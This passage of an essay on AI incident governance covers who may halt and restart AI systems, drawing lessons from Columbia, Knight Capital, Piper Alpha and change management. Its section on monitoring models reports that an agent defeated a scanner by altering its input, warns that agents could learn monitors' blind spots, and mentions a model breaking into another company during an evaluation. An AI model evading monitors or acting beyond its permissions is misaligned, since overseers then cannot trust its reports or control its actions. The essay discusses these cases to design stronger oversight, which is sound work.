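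In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett proposed that AI developers pause certain work when a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities. Developers would resume only after analysing the capability, putting adequate precautions in place and meeting set safety thresholds, so passing the same test again would not be enough.

A calculation shows why this makes sense. Suppose a repair has a 20 percent chance of leaving the fault in place, and the company has a test that catches 70 percent of bad repairs and never rejects a good one. If a halt costs $50,000 and the harm costs $5 million, as assumed earlier, the company should keep the system off while the probability of danger is above 1 percent.

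| Independent tests passed | Chance that the fault remains |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| One | 7.0% |
| Two | 2.2% |
| Three | 0.7% |

The company would need three successful tests to bring the probability below 1 percent, although an alarm that raised it just above 1 percent would have justified stopping. The company uses the same risk limit for stopping and for restarting. It needs more evidence to restart because the incident has shown that something is wrong, and the evidence that the repair worked has to outweigh that.

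A company might go further and accept less risk after a halt than before it, for instance by requiring the probability to fall to 0.2 percent. This needs a separate justification, and the best is that estimates made after a repair are likely to be too optimistic, for the same reasons that repairers are poor judges of their own work. A gap between the limits for halting and restarting also keeps the system from switching on and off whenever a new test slightly changes the estimate, just as a thermostat's gap keeps the heating from restarting every time the room cools by a fraction of a degree.

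The main objection, raised earlier, is that a demanding restart process makes people reluctant to stop. Salem's two routes suggest an answer. When a halt turns out to be false, someone with less authority should be able to end it quickly, after a second person who can read the logs agrees that nothing crossed a boundary. The full process should apply when the danger was real or nobody can explain the alarm.

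The evidence required for a restart should also reflect the harm done by keeping the system off. If patients depend on a halted model, waiting for a third test may hurt more people than it protects, and a limited restart would give the reviewers more time.

Alaga and Schuett's general scheme doesn't specify what precautions would be adequate for each dangerous capability. The calculation above doesn't show this either, because its 20 and 70 percent figures are invented. A company could estimate real figures by recording how often its repairs fail and by deliberately leaving known faults in place to see whether its tests catch them.

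### What a restart file could contain

The approver needs all the evidence in one file. Much of it will come from the people who want the restart, which is acceptable as long as someone else checks it.

| Evidence | What the approver should learn from it | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Timeline and likely cause | What happened, what remains unexplained and how certain the investigators are | An investigator outside the team that ran the system |
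| Exact version and settings | Which weights, tools, network access and safeguards the approval covers | An operations engineer from another project |
| Proof of repair | Whether the fix is working on every machine that needs it | Security staff who did not make the fix |
| Replays of past failures | How many runs staff made, what the safeguards missed and how bad it could have been | Safety researchers who did not train the model |
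| Attempts to cause new failures | Whether attackers found routes that the repair did not cover | An internal attack team or outside testers |
| Search for related faults | Whether other models or systems have the same problem | Safety and security staff together |
| Test of the stop | Whether the automatic halt works, and how long a manual one takes | The people who would be on call |
| Limits and unfinished work | How far the restart extends, what would end it and who must finish each remaining task by when | The approver |
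| Objections | Who disagreed, and why | Anyone who objected |

Approvers should check the exact configuration, because safeguards that work in one configuration may be absent in another. OpenAI switched off its deployment safeguards to measure the models' hacking skills in the cyber evaluation that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Approval to run a model with a monitor should not cover running the same model without one.

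The file includes a test of the stop because OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed on September 20. If a restart depends on someone being able to halt the system again, there needs to be evidence that they can. The file should also record objections in the objectors' own words, because a summary written by the restart's supporters can make a serious concern look minor.

For a small restart, such as a single session that stopped because of a broken test, the first two rows and a short note may be enough. After a model has broken into another company, the approver should expect every row, and should be able to send the file back without proving that the system is dangerous.

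An executive who does not run the project, and whose bonus does not depend on its schedule, could approve a serious restart. Safety staff would first have to agree that the model's behaviour is acceptable, and security staff would have to agree that the barriers work. The operations team would confirm that it can bring the system back in stages, and then do so. As with an aircraft inspection, only someone responsible for both the research and the checks could overrule a refusal.

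### Can a monitoring model give the all-clear?

AI companies increasingly use models to monitor other models, because agents produce far more text than people can read. When a monitor reviews a halted agent's work and finds nothing wrong, that result is evidence about the agent, and its value depends on what the monitor can see and how often it misses problems. Letting the agent resume on that result alone would be quick and inexpensive, but it would also let the agent resume when the monitor had missed a problem.

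The agents may also learn the monitor's blind spots. OpenAI's long-running model defeated a scanner by changing the scanner's input, and a more capable model could try something similar on a monitor that reads its actions or reasoning. If this worked, the monitor would report nothing wrong.

Adding more monitors helps only if they make different mistakes. The three tests in the calculation above reduced the chance of a remaining fault to 0.7 percent because they were independent. If the same monitor were used for all three and missed the same fault each time, the chance could stay close to 7 percent. At Salem, either of two breakers could have shut down the reactor, but both had suffered from the same poor maintenance and both failed. Two monitors built from the same base model, or from the model they monitor, could likewise miss the same problem.

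A company also has nobody to hold responsible if it restarts a system on a monitor's result alone. An executive who approves a bad restart can explain what she knew and lose her job over the decision. If the monitor's result is the only approval, the engineers who built the monitor may say they never approved that particular restart, and the research team may say it relied on the monitor.

Software can still handle small restarts under a rule that a named person has approved. For example, a head of security might decide that a paused session may resume automatically if the alarm came from a known fault in the monitor, the agent has no internet access and no password is involved. She would be accountable for the rule, and staff would check a sample of the sessions resumed under it. If the company changed the agent or the monitor, it would suspend the rule until she had seen new test results.

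## What goes wrong when one team holds all the authority?

A team with all the authority would be judging its own work, and its mistakes would tend to favor whatever its employer rewards it for. However, it could approve a restart faster than safety, security and operations staff who must all agree. It would also know the whole history of the incident and could not blame another department afterwards. A very small company may have no other choice.

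### Each team acting alone

An operations manager has reasons to stop late and restart early. If she also runs the investigation, she can declare the cause found as soon as the machines work again. Everything she writes might be true, because her engineers did repair the machines, but an outsider couldn't tell whether she had searched for other faults and found none or had skipped the search because she wanted to restart the run.

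A misbehaving agent leaves the same traces as an intruder. A security team working alone may therefore treat a fault in the model's behaviour as a break-in and repair only the server, as OpenAI's responders did in July 2026. The team would also have good reasons to keep the details of its defences secret, but that secrecy would hide any alert it had ignored.

Safety teams often write the evaluations a model must pass before release. If the model later does something dangerous, the evaluation may have been poor, but a safety team investigating alone would have to fault its own work to say so. It could instead conclude that the behaviour was new and that no test would have caught it. This is sometimes true, but few outsiders have the model and the tests they would need to check.

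A governance committee would struggle to halt a system at night. If it let engineers act in its place, it would no longer hold all the authority. When deciding on a restart, it would depend on a summary of the evidence, so whoever wrote the summary would largely decide. Its records would probably look the best of the four teams', with minutes, legal advice and a signed approval. But a reader could hardly tell from them whether the committee had understood the evidence or mainly wanted a defence in court.

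A restart file is evidence of good judgement only if a team using good judgement would have been more likely to produce it than a team protecting itself. When one team writes the whole file, an outsider has nothing to compare it with. If a second team forms its own view of the evidence, its agreement supports the first team's judgement, and its disagreement leaves a question that somebody has to answer.

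### The Columbia space shuttle

On February 1, 2003, the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its way back to Earth, killing its seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank 82 seconds after launch and made a hole in the left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, in *Report Volume I* (2003), concluded that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam.

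NASA's shuttle programme office was responsible for schedule and cost, and it also controlled safety, technical requirements and *waivers*, permissions to fly without meeting a requirement. NASA tracked 4,222 shuttle hazards in its most serious category, where a failure would destroy the vehicle and kill the crew, and 3,233 of them had waivers. NASA used waivers for parts it could not redesign or replace, so granting one was not in itself careless, but more than a third of these waivers had not been reviewed in ten years.

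Safety staff had little power to object. Shuttle programme managers decided how much safety work to buy from NASA's regional centres, so the people who checked the programme depended on it for their jobs. At the Johnson Space Center in Houston, one official represented the centre, the shuttle programme and NASA's headquarters safety office, so before each launch he had to give an independent assessment of his own activities.

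The foam strike showed how this worked. Foam had hit shuttles on many earlier flights, and managers had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. Two flights before *Columbia*'s last, a piece from the same part of the tank struck a booster rocket, and NASA flew again without explaining why it had come off. During *Columbia*'s flight, the manager who chaired the mission team looked up the reasoning behind that decision and called it "lousy" in an email. Engineers assessing the new strike asked for pictures of the wing, but managers refused, so the engineers had to prove that the shuttle was in danger without the pictures that could have shown this. The safety staff in the meetings were largely silent.

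An independent safety team would have had a better chance of saving *Columbia* before launch, by refusing to let the shuttle fly until someone had explained why foam kept breaking off the fuel tank. Once the shuttle was in orbit, the team might not have saved it, because a rescue or repair would have been very hard.

NASA had received this advice before, after the shuttle *Challenger* was lost in 1986. The presidential commission on the accident found that NASA's management structure had let flight safety problems bypass key shuttle managers, and it recommended a safety office with direct authority and enough staff of its own. NASA created the office, but much of the safety work still depended on the programmes for funding. Reviewers criticised that dependence in 1990, and others questioned the independence of NASA's safety staff in 1999 and 2002. A company would make the same mistake if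 it created a safety department but left the department's budget with the research division.

The Board therefore wanted to move authority out of the programme. It proposed an independent technical authority that would:

- own the technical standards and be the only body able to waive them;
- decide which events counted as anomalies;
- verify for itself that a shuttle was ready to launch;
- receive its money directly from NASA headquarters, with no responsibility for schedule or cost.

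Board member Stephen Turcotte put the reason simply, as Warwick reported: "The programme should not be deciding its own margins."

The power to decide what counts as an anomaly is easy to overlook. If the people who want an AI run to continue can classify an alert as expected behaviour, they may never need anyone's permission to continue. AI companies also have an equivalent of NASA's waivers, such as an exemption that lets one experiment use the internet. An AI company starts far more runs than NASA launched shuttles, so an independent reviewer could not examine every run, but could approve the types of exemption and check a sample.

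The Board's evidence that separation works came mostly from comparisons. The US Navy's reactor programme, where the people who own the safety requirements aren't responsible for cost or schedule, had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that verifies rockets for the US Air Force, reported a failure rate of 2.9 percent for the launches it verified, against 14.6 percent for commercial launches. These figures are encouraging but don't isolate the effect of separation, because the Navy also trains its crews constantly and the two groups of launches may have used different rockets.

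### The "no-go" of 2006

In July 2005, Discovery made the first shuttle flight after the accident, and a one-pound piece of foam came off its tank. NASA removed the part that had shed it. The tank still had 37 smaller pieces of foam, called ice-frost ramps, that covered brackets. Engineers tested a new ramp design in a wind tunnel, but it did worse than the old one. NASA then had to decide whether to fly in July 2006 with the ramps unchanged.

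About 20 senior officials voted at the flight readiness review in June, according to Kestenbaum (2006). Bryan O'Connor, NASA's head of safety, and Chris Scolese, its chief engineer, voted "no go". Both crossed out the words of agreement on the launch certificate and handwrote their objections, as Harwood (2006) reported in *Opposition to flight hinges on risk to shuttle, not crew*. A group of propulsion engineers from three NASA centres also considered the risk unacceptable, according to NASASpaceflight's *Dissent against STS-121 launch was widespread* (2006).

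NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, decided to launch the shuttle. He argued that foam might damage it but would not kill the crew, who could shelter in the International Space Station until a second shuttle fetched them. He also wanted to finish building the station before the shuttles retired in 2010. O'Connor and Scolese accepted his decision and did not appeal. In *NASA Statement on Decision to Launch Shuttle Discovery* (2006), they said they believed the crew could return safely, although they still wanted NASA to redesign the ramps first.

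Discovery launched on July 4 and came back safely, but one safe flight is weak evidence about who was right. NASA's engineers had rated a catastrophe as "probable" over about 100 flights. If "probable" meant a 50 percent chance, the risk on any one flight was about 0.7 percent, so a safe return was very likely even if the objectors were correct. Over the 17 or so flights NASA still planned, the risk would have added up to about 11 percent.

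Although the objection was overruled, the separation of duties was in some ways a clear improvement on 2003. The objection reached the top, the programme did not settle the matter itself, and the person who accepted the risk gave his name and his reasons. According to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Officials Explain Dissent Over Shuttle Launch*, O'Connor told reporters that he voted "no go" partly to make sure the decision went up to Griffin, so in that respect his vote worked.

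Griffin may no longer have been open to persuasion. SpaceNews reported that he had announced in April, two months before the vote, that the shuttle would fly with the old ramps. NASA's rules normally sent a dissent to a second review at a higher level. But Griffin attended the first review and accepted the risk there, as O'Connor explained in *Officials tell reporters about 'no-go' shuttle launch votes* (Harwood, 2006), so the objection and the appeal took place in the same meeting. The two officials also had less power than a 2002 proposal would have given them. It would have given an independent safety office one of "three keys" to each launch, which the office could refuse to turn to stop the launch.

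The 2006 vote is good evidence that NASA had separated the duty to object from the duty to decide, but weaker evidence that an objection could change a decision. Only a series of cases could settle that. Staff will conclude that objecting is a formality if executives overrule every objection for five years. But if executives never overrule one, the objectors are in effect making the decisions, and someone should be checking them.

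An AI company should be careful about copying Griffin's reasoning. He said he was risking a vehicle and the future of a programme, both of which were his responsibility, and the astronauts knew the risk they were taking. An executive who restarts a dangerous agent over the safety team's objection may be accepting a risk for strangers who have never heard of the decision. Recording the objection seems enough when only the company would bear the loss, but a refusal by safety or security staff should carry more weight when outsiders would bear it, for example by keeping the system off until the board has heard both sides.

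### The three lines model

Banks and many other companies use a more general scheme than NASA's, the *three lines of defence*, which became popular after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) explains how an AI developer could adopt it.

| Line | Who belongs to it at an AI developer | What they do | What critics say goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
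| First | Research leads and product managers, up to the executive in charge of research or products | Do the work and manage its risks | Employers reward them for profit more than caution |
| Second | Risk management, legal and compliance staff | Advise the first line, monitor it and challenge it | They grow too close to the first line or lack the skill to challenge it |
| Third | Internal auditors, who report to the board | Check the work of the other two lines | They arrive too late or side with management |

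The scheme's main benefit is exposing gaps. Two teams may each assume that the other is handling a risk, and an auditor who has to record who manages each risk should discover that nobody is managing it. The scheme also gives the board a source of information other than the executives it oversees. In 2022, Schuett found no public sign that the medium-sized AI laboratories had adopted the scheme, and such companies usually had no internal audit team.

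There is little evidence that the three lines of defence model reduces risk. In a 2015 survey, 75 percent of the internal auditors who knew the model said their organisation followed it, but Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it works. He still thinks it is plausible that it does. He also reports a common complaint that when several people are in charge, nobody really is, and another that the second line may not realise it sees only what the first line chooses to show it. That would be especially dangerous after an AI incident, because the research team usually controls the logs.

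Schuett suggests that AI companies should arguably avoid giving second-line duties to their technical safety teams, because people in those teams rarely think of themselves as risk managers. This is hard to follow for halts and restarts, because a compliance officer can't judge whether retraining has removed an unwanted behavior. The company needs safety researchers to challenge a restart, so it would have to assign them that duty explicitly.

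The model also doesn't specify who can stop a system. Staff in the second line monitor and challenge, but the first line still runs the system and manages its risks. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Real Question to Ask About AI Governance*, the executive in charge of AI governance at Adobe argues that most corporate programmes fail on this point. Ethics officers and responsible-AI teams can raise concerns, but the power to shut down a model generally belongs to someone whose main job is to ship products and meet revenue targets. In *Who Is Authorized to Shut Off the Bank's AI?*, Duffus and May (2026) similarly think few banks could name the person authorised to stop a faulty system.

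Adobe names an owner for every AI system and has a central steering committee that reports to the trust and security organisation, so the person who can refuse a system doesn't work for someone who profits from its approval. This is sensible and follows the same reasoning as the Columbia board's proposal, but the executive gives no figures about other companies and no example of the committee stopping a product. The committee has "escalation authority", which may only mean that it can pass a problem upwards. Placing it under security also has a drawback if security staff tend to see every fault as a break-in.

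### When more reviewers make things worse

Taking power away from one team usually means adding reviewers, but *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (Sagan, 2004) gives a strong reason to doubt that this helps. Sagan, a Stanford political scientist, wrote after the September 11 attacks, when officials were rushing to add guards at American nuclear sites. He argued that extra guards could make a site less secure in three ways. They can fail together, for instance when one of them is working for the attackers. Each can become less careful because he relies on the others. And managers who feel well protected may take risks they would otherwise have avoided.

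Failing together matters most for a restart. Suppose three reviewers examine a repair, each misses 30 percent of faults, and any of them can refuse the restart. If their errors were independent, all three would miss only 2.7 percent of faults, as in the earlier example of people watching for danger. Now suppose that in half of cases they all see the same flawed evidence, such as a log with the crucial entries missing, and err together. In those cases three reviewers are no better than one:

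0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 2.7% ≈ 16%

The three reviewers now miss about six times as many faults as the simple calculation predicts. The next table shows what would and wouldn't help.

| Arrangement | Faults that everyone misses |
|---|---|
| One reviewer | 30% |
| Three reviewers, erring together in half of cases | 16% |
| Four reviewers, erring together in half of cases | 15.4% |
| One hundred reviewers, erring together in half of cases | 15% |
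| Two reviewers whose errors are independent | 9% |
| Three reviewers, erring together in one case in ten | 5.4% |

Two people who each gather their own evidence do better than a hundred who, half the time, all rely on the same bad log. A company worried about a restart should therefore pay for a second source of evidence before it adds another approver.

Shared faults can also undermine a backup plan. Under NASA's rescue plan for Discovery, the second shuttle would have flown with the same ice-frost ramps as the first. O'Connor acknowledged that NASA would have no time to redesign them and would have to think hard before launching the rescue.

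*Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) uses Sagan's own figures to examine the loss of care. In Sagan's example, a single guard is 75 percent effective, and each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn thought it more plausible that each addition reduces effectiveness by a fixed proportion. The percentages below give the chance that at least one guard succeeds, assuming the guards succeed or fail independently.

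| Guards | Each addition takes off 15 points | Each addition takes off 15 percent | Each addition takes off 5 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Under Sagan's assumption, a third guard slightly reduces security and a sixth makes the whole force useless. Under Bunn's two milder assumptions, extra guards either help a great deal or make no difference after the fourth. Bunn pointed out that no public data showed which assumption is right, and that sites around the world use large guard forces without apparent collapse. Under all three assumptions, though, a second guard improves security by at least nine percentage points. This supports adding one independent reviewer to a restart, but the case for adding a fifth is much weaker.

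Overconfidence can cancel the gain from adding reviewers. In the earlier example, 20 percent of repairs leave the fault in place. A single reviewer who misses 30 percent of these lets through faulty repairs equal to 6 percent of all repairs. If the company adds two reviewers, the miss rate falls only to 16 percent because reviewers sometimes make the same mistake. Engineers then start submitting rougher repairs, trusting the reviewers to catch problems. If the share of bad repairs rises above about 37 percent, the company has more faulty restarts than it had with one reviewer. It can watch for this by recording how many repairs fail review, though a rising number may mean either that reviewers are getting better or that engineers are getting careless.

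Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system and found support for two of Sagan's three hypotheses, including the one about guards failing together. A simulation only works out what follows from its assumptions, so it can't show how often real guards behave this way. Bunn also noted a benefit that Sagan's argument leaves out, which is that a larger force has enough people for a two-person rule on the most sensitive tasks, so that no insider does them alone.

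Sagan's argument is therefore stronger against adding reviewers than against separating duties. The Columbia board, which cited an earlier book of his, warned that additional protective layers "are not always the best choice". Its main remedy was to transfer the power to grant waivers from the programme to somebody else, which does not require another signature on every decision.

### What independence requires

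Reviewers need information that the people they review can't filter. *Columbia*'s engineers needed pictures of the wing and had to ask the programme for them. Someone reviewing an AI restart should be able to read the original logs and run the model in isolation without having to ask the research team. Direct access is also the surest way to lower the share of cases in which everyone is wrong together. If only one log exists, the reviewers could at least examine it separately and write down their conclusions before they discuss it.

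The reporting line matters most when the reviewer says no. Neither her manager nor the person who decides her next promotion should be the one who wants the system restarted. She also needs a way to reach the chief executive or the board without going through the research division. Leaders have to want the bad news, too. In the Navy's reactor programme, managers who hear no dissenting opinion are responsible for making the critical examination themselves.

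Whether reviewers stay independent depends on who controls their budget. A project that pays for its own reviewers can reduce their number in a lean year without overruling any of them. For AI, the budget has to include computing time, because a safety team that borrows processors from the research team can't repeat a failure 3,000 times while researchers are waiting for the same machines. A reviewer who owns shares in the company also gains when its products sell, even if her bonus doesn't depend on a launch date. Changing whom she reports to within the company doesn't remove that interest, which is one reason to have outsiders examine the most serious restarts.

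Reviewers can also be too independent. The Columbia board found that NASA's system safety engineers worked apart from mainstream engineering and had too little influence on the shuttle's design. Reviewers who never work with the engineers will miss what isn't in the logs, and the engineers may stop taking them seriously. The Navy's reactor programme addresses this by regularly moving senior headquarters staff into field jobs. An AI company could have engineers spend a year on the review team, as long as none of them reviews a system they helped to build.

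## What does change management in other industries teach?

A company can keep reviewers independent even when they work closely with engineers if it decides in advance who does each step. Many organisations already do this for their computer systems through *change management*, a procedure for proposing, checking, approving, making and reviewing changes to a working system. Restarting an AI system after a repair is this kind of change, because the repaired system differs from the one the company halted. Oil platforms and chemical plants have similar procedures, partly because of accidents in which someone restarted equipment without knowing what others had done to it.

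### How a controlled change works

ITIL, a widely used body of guidance on running computer services, defines a change as anything a company adds, modifies or removes that could directly or indirectly affect a service, according to O'Reilly's *Value Streams for New Services*.

Suppose an engineer wants to open a network route for a group of research machines. She files a request describing the change and its purpose. A colleague assesses what could go wrong and what else depends on those machines, and someone with authority approves the request. A different engineer then makes the change at an agreed time, and another person checks that it worked. If it didn't, staff follow a prepared plan to undo the change, which is called a *rollback*.

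The US tax agency's rules follow this sequence closely. The IRS's *Change Management Policy* (2026) requires separate people or roles to initiate, assess, authorise, implement and validate each change, and bars any individual from controlling a change from start to finish. Staff must also record which parts of the system the change affects, which helps in an incident because investigators usually start by finding out what changed.

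NIST's *SP 800-53*, the catalogue that contains the separation-of-duties control AC-5, covers change management in several controls. Under CM-3, an organisation decides which kinds of change to control, reviews each proposed change for its effects on security and privacy, and records its decisions. CM-5 requires the organisation to enforce limits on who can physically or electronically alter the system, so that nobody can skip the review.

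NIST also lists optional additions. Software can block a change until the approvals arrive, or halt parts of a system when someone has altered its settings without authorisation. Under *dual authorisation*, two qualified people must approve and implement a change, and both are accountable for it. NIST suggests rotating this duty to make collusion harder.

An AI company has to decide carefully what to control, which is the first step in CM-3. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, its *system prompt* (the standing instructions it receives before a user's message), its tools, its network access and its monitors. If the company reviews only changes to weights and code, someone could rewrite the system prompt without review.

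### Standard, normal and emergency changes

ITIL sorts changes into three classes, which Metro State University's *Change Enablement* summarises. The AI examples here are additions.

| Class | What it covers | Who authorises it | Possible AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Routine, low-risk changes with a documented procedure | Someone who approved the procedure in advance | Reopening a session that a known monitor fault had paused |
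| Normal | Changes that staff must assess and schedule individually | A designated person or group, chosen according to the risk | Restarting a model after retraining it |
| Emergency | Urgent changes during a serious incident | Someone with authority to act quickly | Cutting off an agent's internet access |

ITIL's current edition encourages companies to let colleagues or automated tests authorise many normal changes, rather than sending them all to a committee. *ITIL 4 Plan, Implement and Control* (2025), an exam paper from ITIL's owner, PeopleCert, quotes guidance that authority should be close to the work, and that sending many decisions upward can create an "illusion of control".

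Staff make an emergency change first and review it afterwards because the damage may grow while an approver reads the request. The IRS lets staff record the change as soon as practicable, assess what they can beforehand and complete the assessment later. If they can't fully separate the duties, they must use other safeguards and justify the exception in writing. The review checks whether they needed the change, whether it had side effects and what caused the incident. It also gives someone a reason to remove a hasty fix that might otherwise stay for years.

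The IRS policy forbids staff to close the record of an emergency change before the review is complete, but it also has software close any record that has awaited review for more than 60 days, unless the process owner approves an exception. Someone who wanted to avoid a review might only have to wait. An AI company should send overdue reviews to a more senior person instead.

Copying the emergency class directly could also let a manager restart a halted model and postpone the review until it was running again. In most IT departments the emergency is an outage, and the emergency change restores the service. The IRS definition includes changes that prevent significant disruption to a service, so a manager could classify the restart as an emergency. When a company halts a model for its behaviour, it should treat the halt as the emergency change and the restart as a normal one.

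### Knight Capital, August 1, 2012

Knight Capital, a US brokerage firm, lost more than $460 million after a technician failed to install new software on one server, according to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

The software was for Knight's order router, which divided customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Knight meant the new code to replace Power Peg, an old function that it had stopped using in 2003 but left on the servers. In 2005, Knight had moved the counter that Power Peg relied on to detect completed orders, without testing whether Power Peg still worked. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on.

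Knight began installing the code in stages on July 27. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and no written procedure required a second technician to check the work. When trading opened on August 1, seven servers handled the orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending orders because its check for when to stop no longer worked. In about 45 minutes, Knight made more than 4 million trades while processing 212 customer orders.

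From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 emails that named the router and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the market opened at 9:30, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Their monitoring screen didn't display the limit and couldn't stop the orders.

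Knight's technology team looked for the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and those servers started running Power Peg too. The repair backfired because the danger was in the old code, though undoing the latest change is a sensible first guess when software fails. If they had disconnected the router first, a wrong guess would have done little harm. The loss averaged about $10 million a minute, so even a brief disconnection would have been worthwhile.

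Knight had left some duties with one person or team and hadn't assigned others to anyone.

| Duty | Who had it |
|---|---|
| Installing the new code | One technician, without a second check |
| Confirming that all eight servers had it | Nobody |
| Reading the error emails | A group, with no clear duty to act on them |
| Keeping the firm within its trading limits | Staff who had to know the limits and watch a screen |
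| Deciding when to disconnect the router | Nobody with clear instructions |
| Diagnosing and repairing the fault | The technology team, with no incident procedure to guide it |
| Approving regular reviews of the controls | A senior member of the business unit concerned |

The SEC concluded that a simple double-check could have prevented the disaster at Knight. It probably could have, if the second technician had checked all eight servers instead of reading the first technician's notes. But a second approver wouldn't have made anyone read the emails or told the staff when to disconnect. Knight needed to make someone responsible for those tasks before dividing duties could help.

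Knight Capital's earlier reviews had been too narrow. In October 2011 a trading desk mistakenly used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system involved but didn't broadly examine whether other systems could send erroneous orders. Its compliance reviews mostly checked that existing controls worked and didn't consider the damage a faulty order router could do. An AI company could make the same mistake by closing only the network route an agent had used, without checking for others.

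Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case. The SEC (2013) said it was the first enforcement action under its market access rule, which requires brokers to control the risks of connecting to exchanges.

### Piper Alpha, July 6, 1988

Piper Alpha was an oil and gas platform in the North Sea that exploded and burned after its night shift restarted a pump. The Chemical Engineer's *Piper Alpha* reports that 61 of the 226 people on board survived. Two rescuers also died, bringing the death toll to 167. Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry, which reported in 1990.

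The platform used a *permit to work* system, in which a written permit allows particular people to do a particular job under stated conditions. A central office issued the permits so that one job wouldn't conflict with another (Oil & Gas Journal, 1990).

Two pumps, A and B, handled condensate, a flammable liquid that separates from natural gas. One normally ran while the other was on standby. On July 6 the day shift isolated pump A for an overhaul and removed its pressure safety valve for testing. According to Loss Prevention Bulletin (2018), these jobs had separate permits. By the time the valve was ready, no lifting gear was available to put it back, so workers left it off overnight with a metal plate over the open pipe.

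Pump B stopped that evening and wouldn't restart. Without a working pump, Piper Alpha and two neighbouring platforms would have had to shut down, according to Human Factors 101's *Piper Alpha*. The night shift knew that the overhaul of pump A hadn't begun, so they had some reason to think the pump was usable. They didn't know about the missing valve. Its position couldn't be seen from the pump, and its suspended permit wasn't displayed in the control room.

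Cullen believed the leak followed their attempt to restart the pump, according to Hansard (1990), the record of UK parliamentary debates. Loss Prevention Bulletin reports that as little as 30 kilograms of condensate probably escaped past the plate before the first explosion. Cullen could call this only the most likely explanation, because little physical evidence remained and none of the platform's senior managers had survived.

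The Press and Journal's *Piper Alpha Cullen report left no stone unturned* recounts that Cullen found failings in the shift handover and in how staff used the permit system. He also criticised the managers of Occidental, which ran the Piper Alpha platform, for taking the lack of reported problems as a sign that the permit system was working. An AI company could make the same mistake by assuming that its restart process works because nobody has complained about it.

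The two permits divided the work, but no one had a complete view of the pump. A halted AI system could have the same problem. A security engineer might have disconnected a monitor while a researcher was testing new weights, each with approval. Whoever approves the restart needs one list of all unfinished work on that system, across all teams.

Piper Alpha's crew had also weakened a safeguard by setting the fire pumps to manual whenever divers were in the water. They did this to protect the divers, and continued despite a recommendation to change the practice. After the first explosion, nobody could start the pumps by hand, according to Road Safety Education Victoria's *Piper Alpha drilling platform explosion*. A company that switches off an AI safeguard for a test should keep it off for as short a time as possible and make a named person responsible for turning it back on.

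### The platforms that kept pumping

Pipelines connected Piper Alpha to two other platforms, Claymore and Tartan. Both kept producing oil after the first explosion, and this helped feed the fire. Claymore's manager continued for about an hour while he tried to contact Piper Alpha and company staff onshore, although a senior colleague urged him to stop production.

Explanations for this delay differ. Road Safety Education Victoria blames company pressure to keep producing. The explosion had also disrupted communications, so the managers couldn't easily find out how bad the fire was. According to some accounts, the managers lacked permission to stop; according to others, they had the authority but were reluctant to use it. An AI company should guard against each of these problems by stating that the person in charge may stop without asking permission, and that losing contact with a connected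 system in trouble is a reason to stop.

An earlier shutdown might not have saved the platform, because the pipelines already held large amounts of high-pressure gas that the neighbouring platforms couldn't have released quickly. The gas lines burst one after another. But less oil might have slowed the fire and given people more time to escape.

AI systems can have similar connections. A cloud provider may run copies of a developer's model for its own customers, or one company's agents may depend on another's. If the developer finds that its model is breaking into other systems, it can halt its own copies, but the provider has to stop the rest. The two companies should agree beforehand how the developer will alert the provider and who there can act at night.

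### Permits, locks and reviews before startup

Cullen recommended that permit systems include a way to lock and label the valves that isolate equipment. He thought it neither necessary nor practicable for every company to use the same system, according to Hansard's *Offshore Installations*.

Under section 1910.147 of the US federal workplace safety regulations, a worker who services a machine isolates its power and normally fits a personal lock to keep it off. Generally, only that worker may remove the lock. When several people work on the same machine, each attaches a lock to a shared device, so the machine can't start until the last person has finished. The section also requires an orderly transfer of this protection between shifts.

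The rule lets an employer have an absent worker's lock removed after verifying that the worker isn't on site and making reasonable efforts to contact them. The employer must also make sure the worker knows about the removal before they start work again. Without this exception, supervisors would probably keep spare keys and use them whenever a lock was inconvenient.

If each crew on Piper Alpha had put its own lock on pump A, the night shift would have had to find out who was still working on the pump before restarting it. Unlike a permit, which somebody has to read, a lock prevents a restart even when the handover fails.

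An AI company could build a similar lock in software. An investigator copying evidence and a security engineer replacing passwords would each place a hold on the model and give a reason, and the computers would not load it until both had released their holds. Staff should use holds only for unfinished work and take any objections to the restart to the person who approves it. Otherwise, every engineer with access to the software would have a permanent veto. The company would also have to remind staff to use the holds, since their own safety seldom depends on doing so.

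Section 1910.119, which covers plants that handle highly hazardous chemicals, addresses the change itself. Before making a change other than a like-for-like replacement, a company must consider:

- the technical reason for the change and its effect on health and safety;
- any new operating procedures it requires;
- how long it will last;
- who has to authorise it.

The company must also inform and train the affected staff before startup. For new plants and significant modifications, it then carries out a *pre-startup safety review* to confirm that the equipment matches its design, adequate operating and emergency procedures are in place, and the operators have been trained. The same regulation requires written instructions on when an emergency shutdown is necessary and who is responsible for it, whereas Knight had no equivalent instructions for its router.

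A pre-startup review would suit AI restarts because it covers staff and procedures as well as the repaired equipment. Otherwise, an on-call engineer might be responsible for a restarted model without knowing that its monitor had changed. Someone still has to recognise that a change needs a review, and the January repair at Salem went wrong at that step.

### Evidence against approval boards

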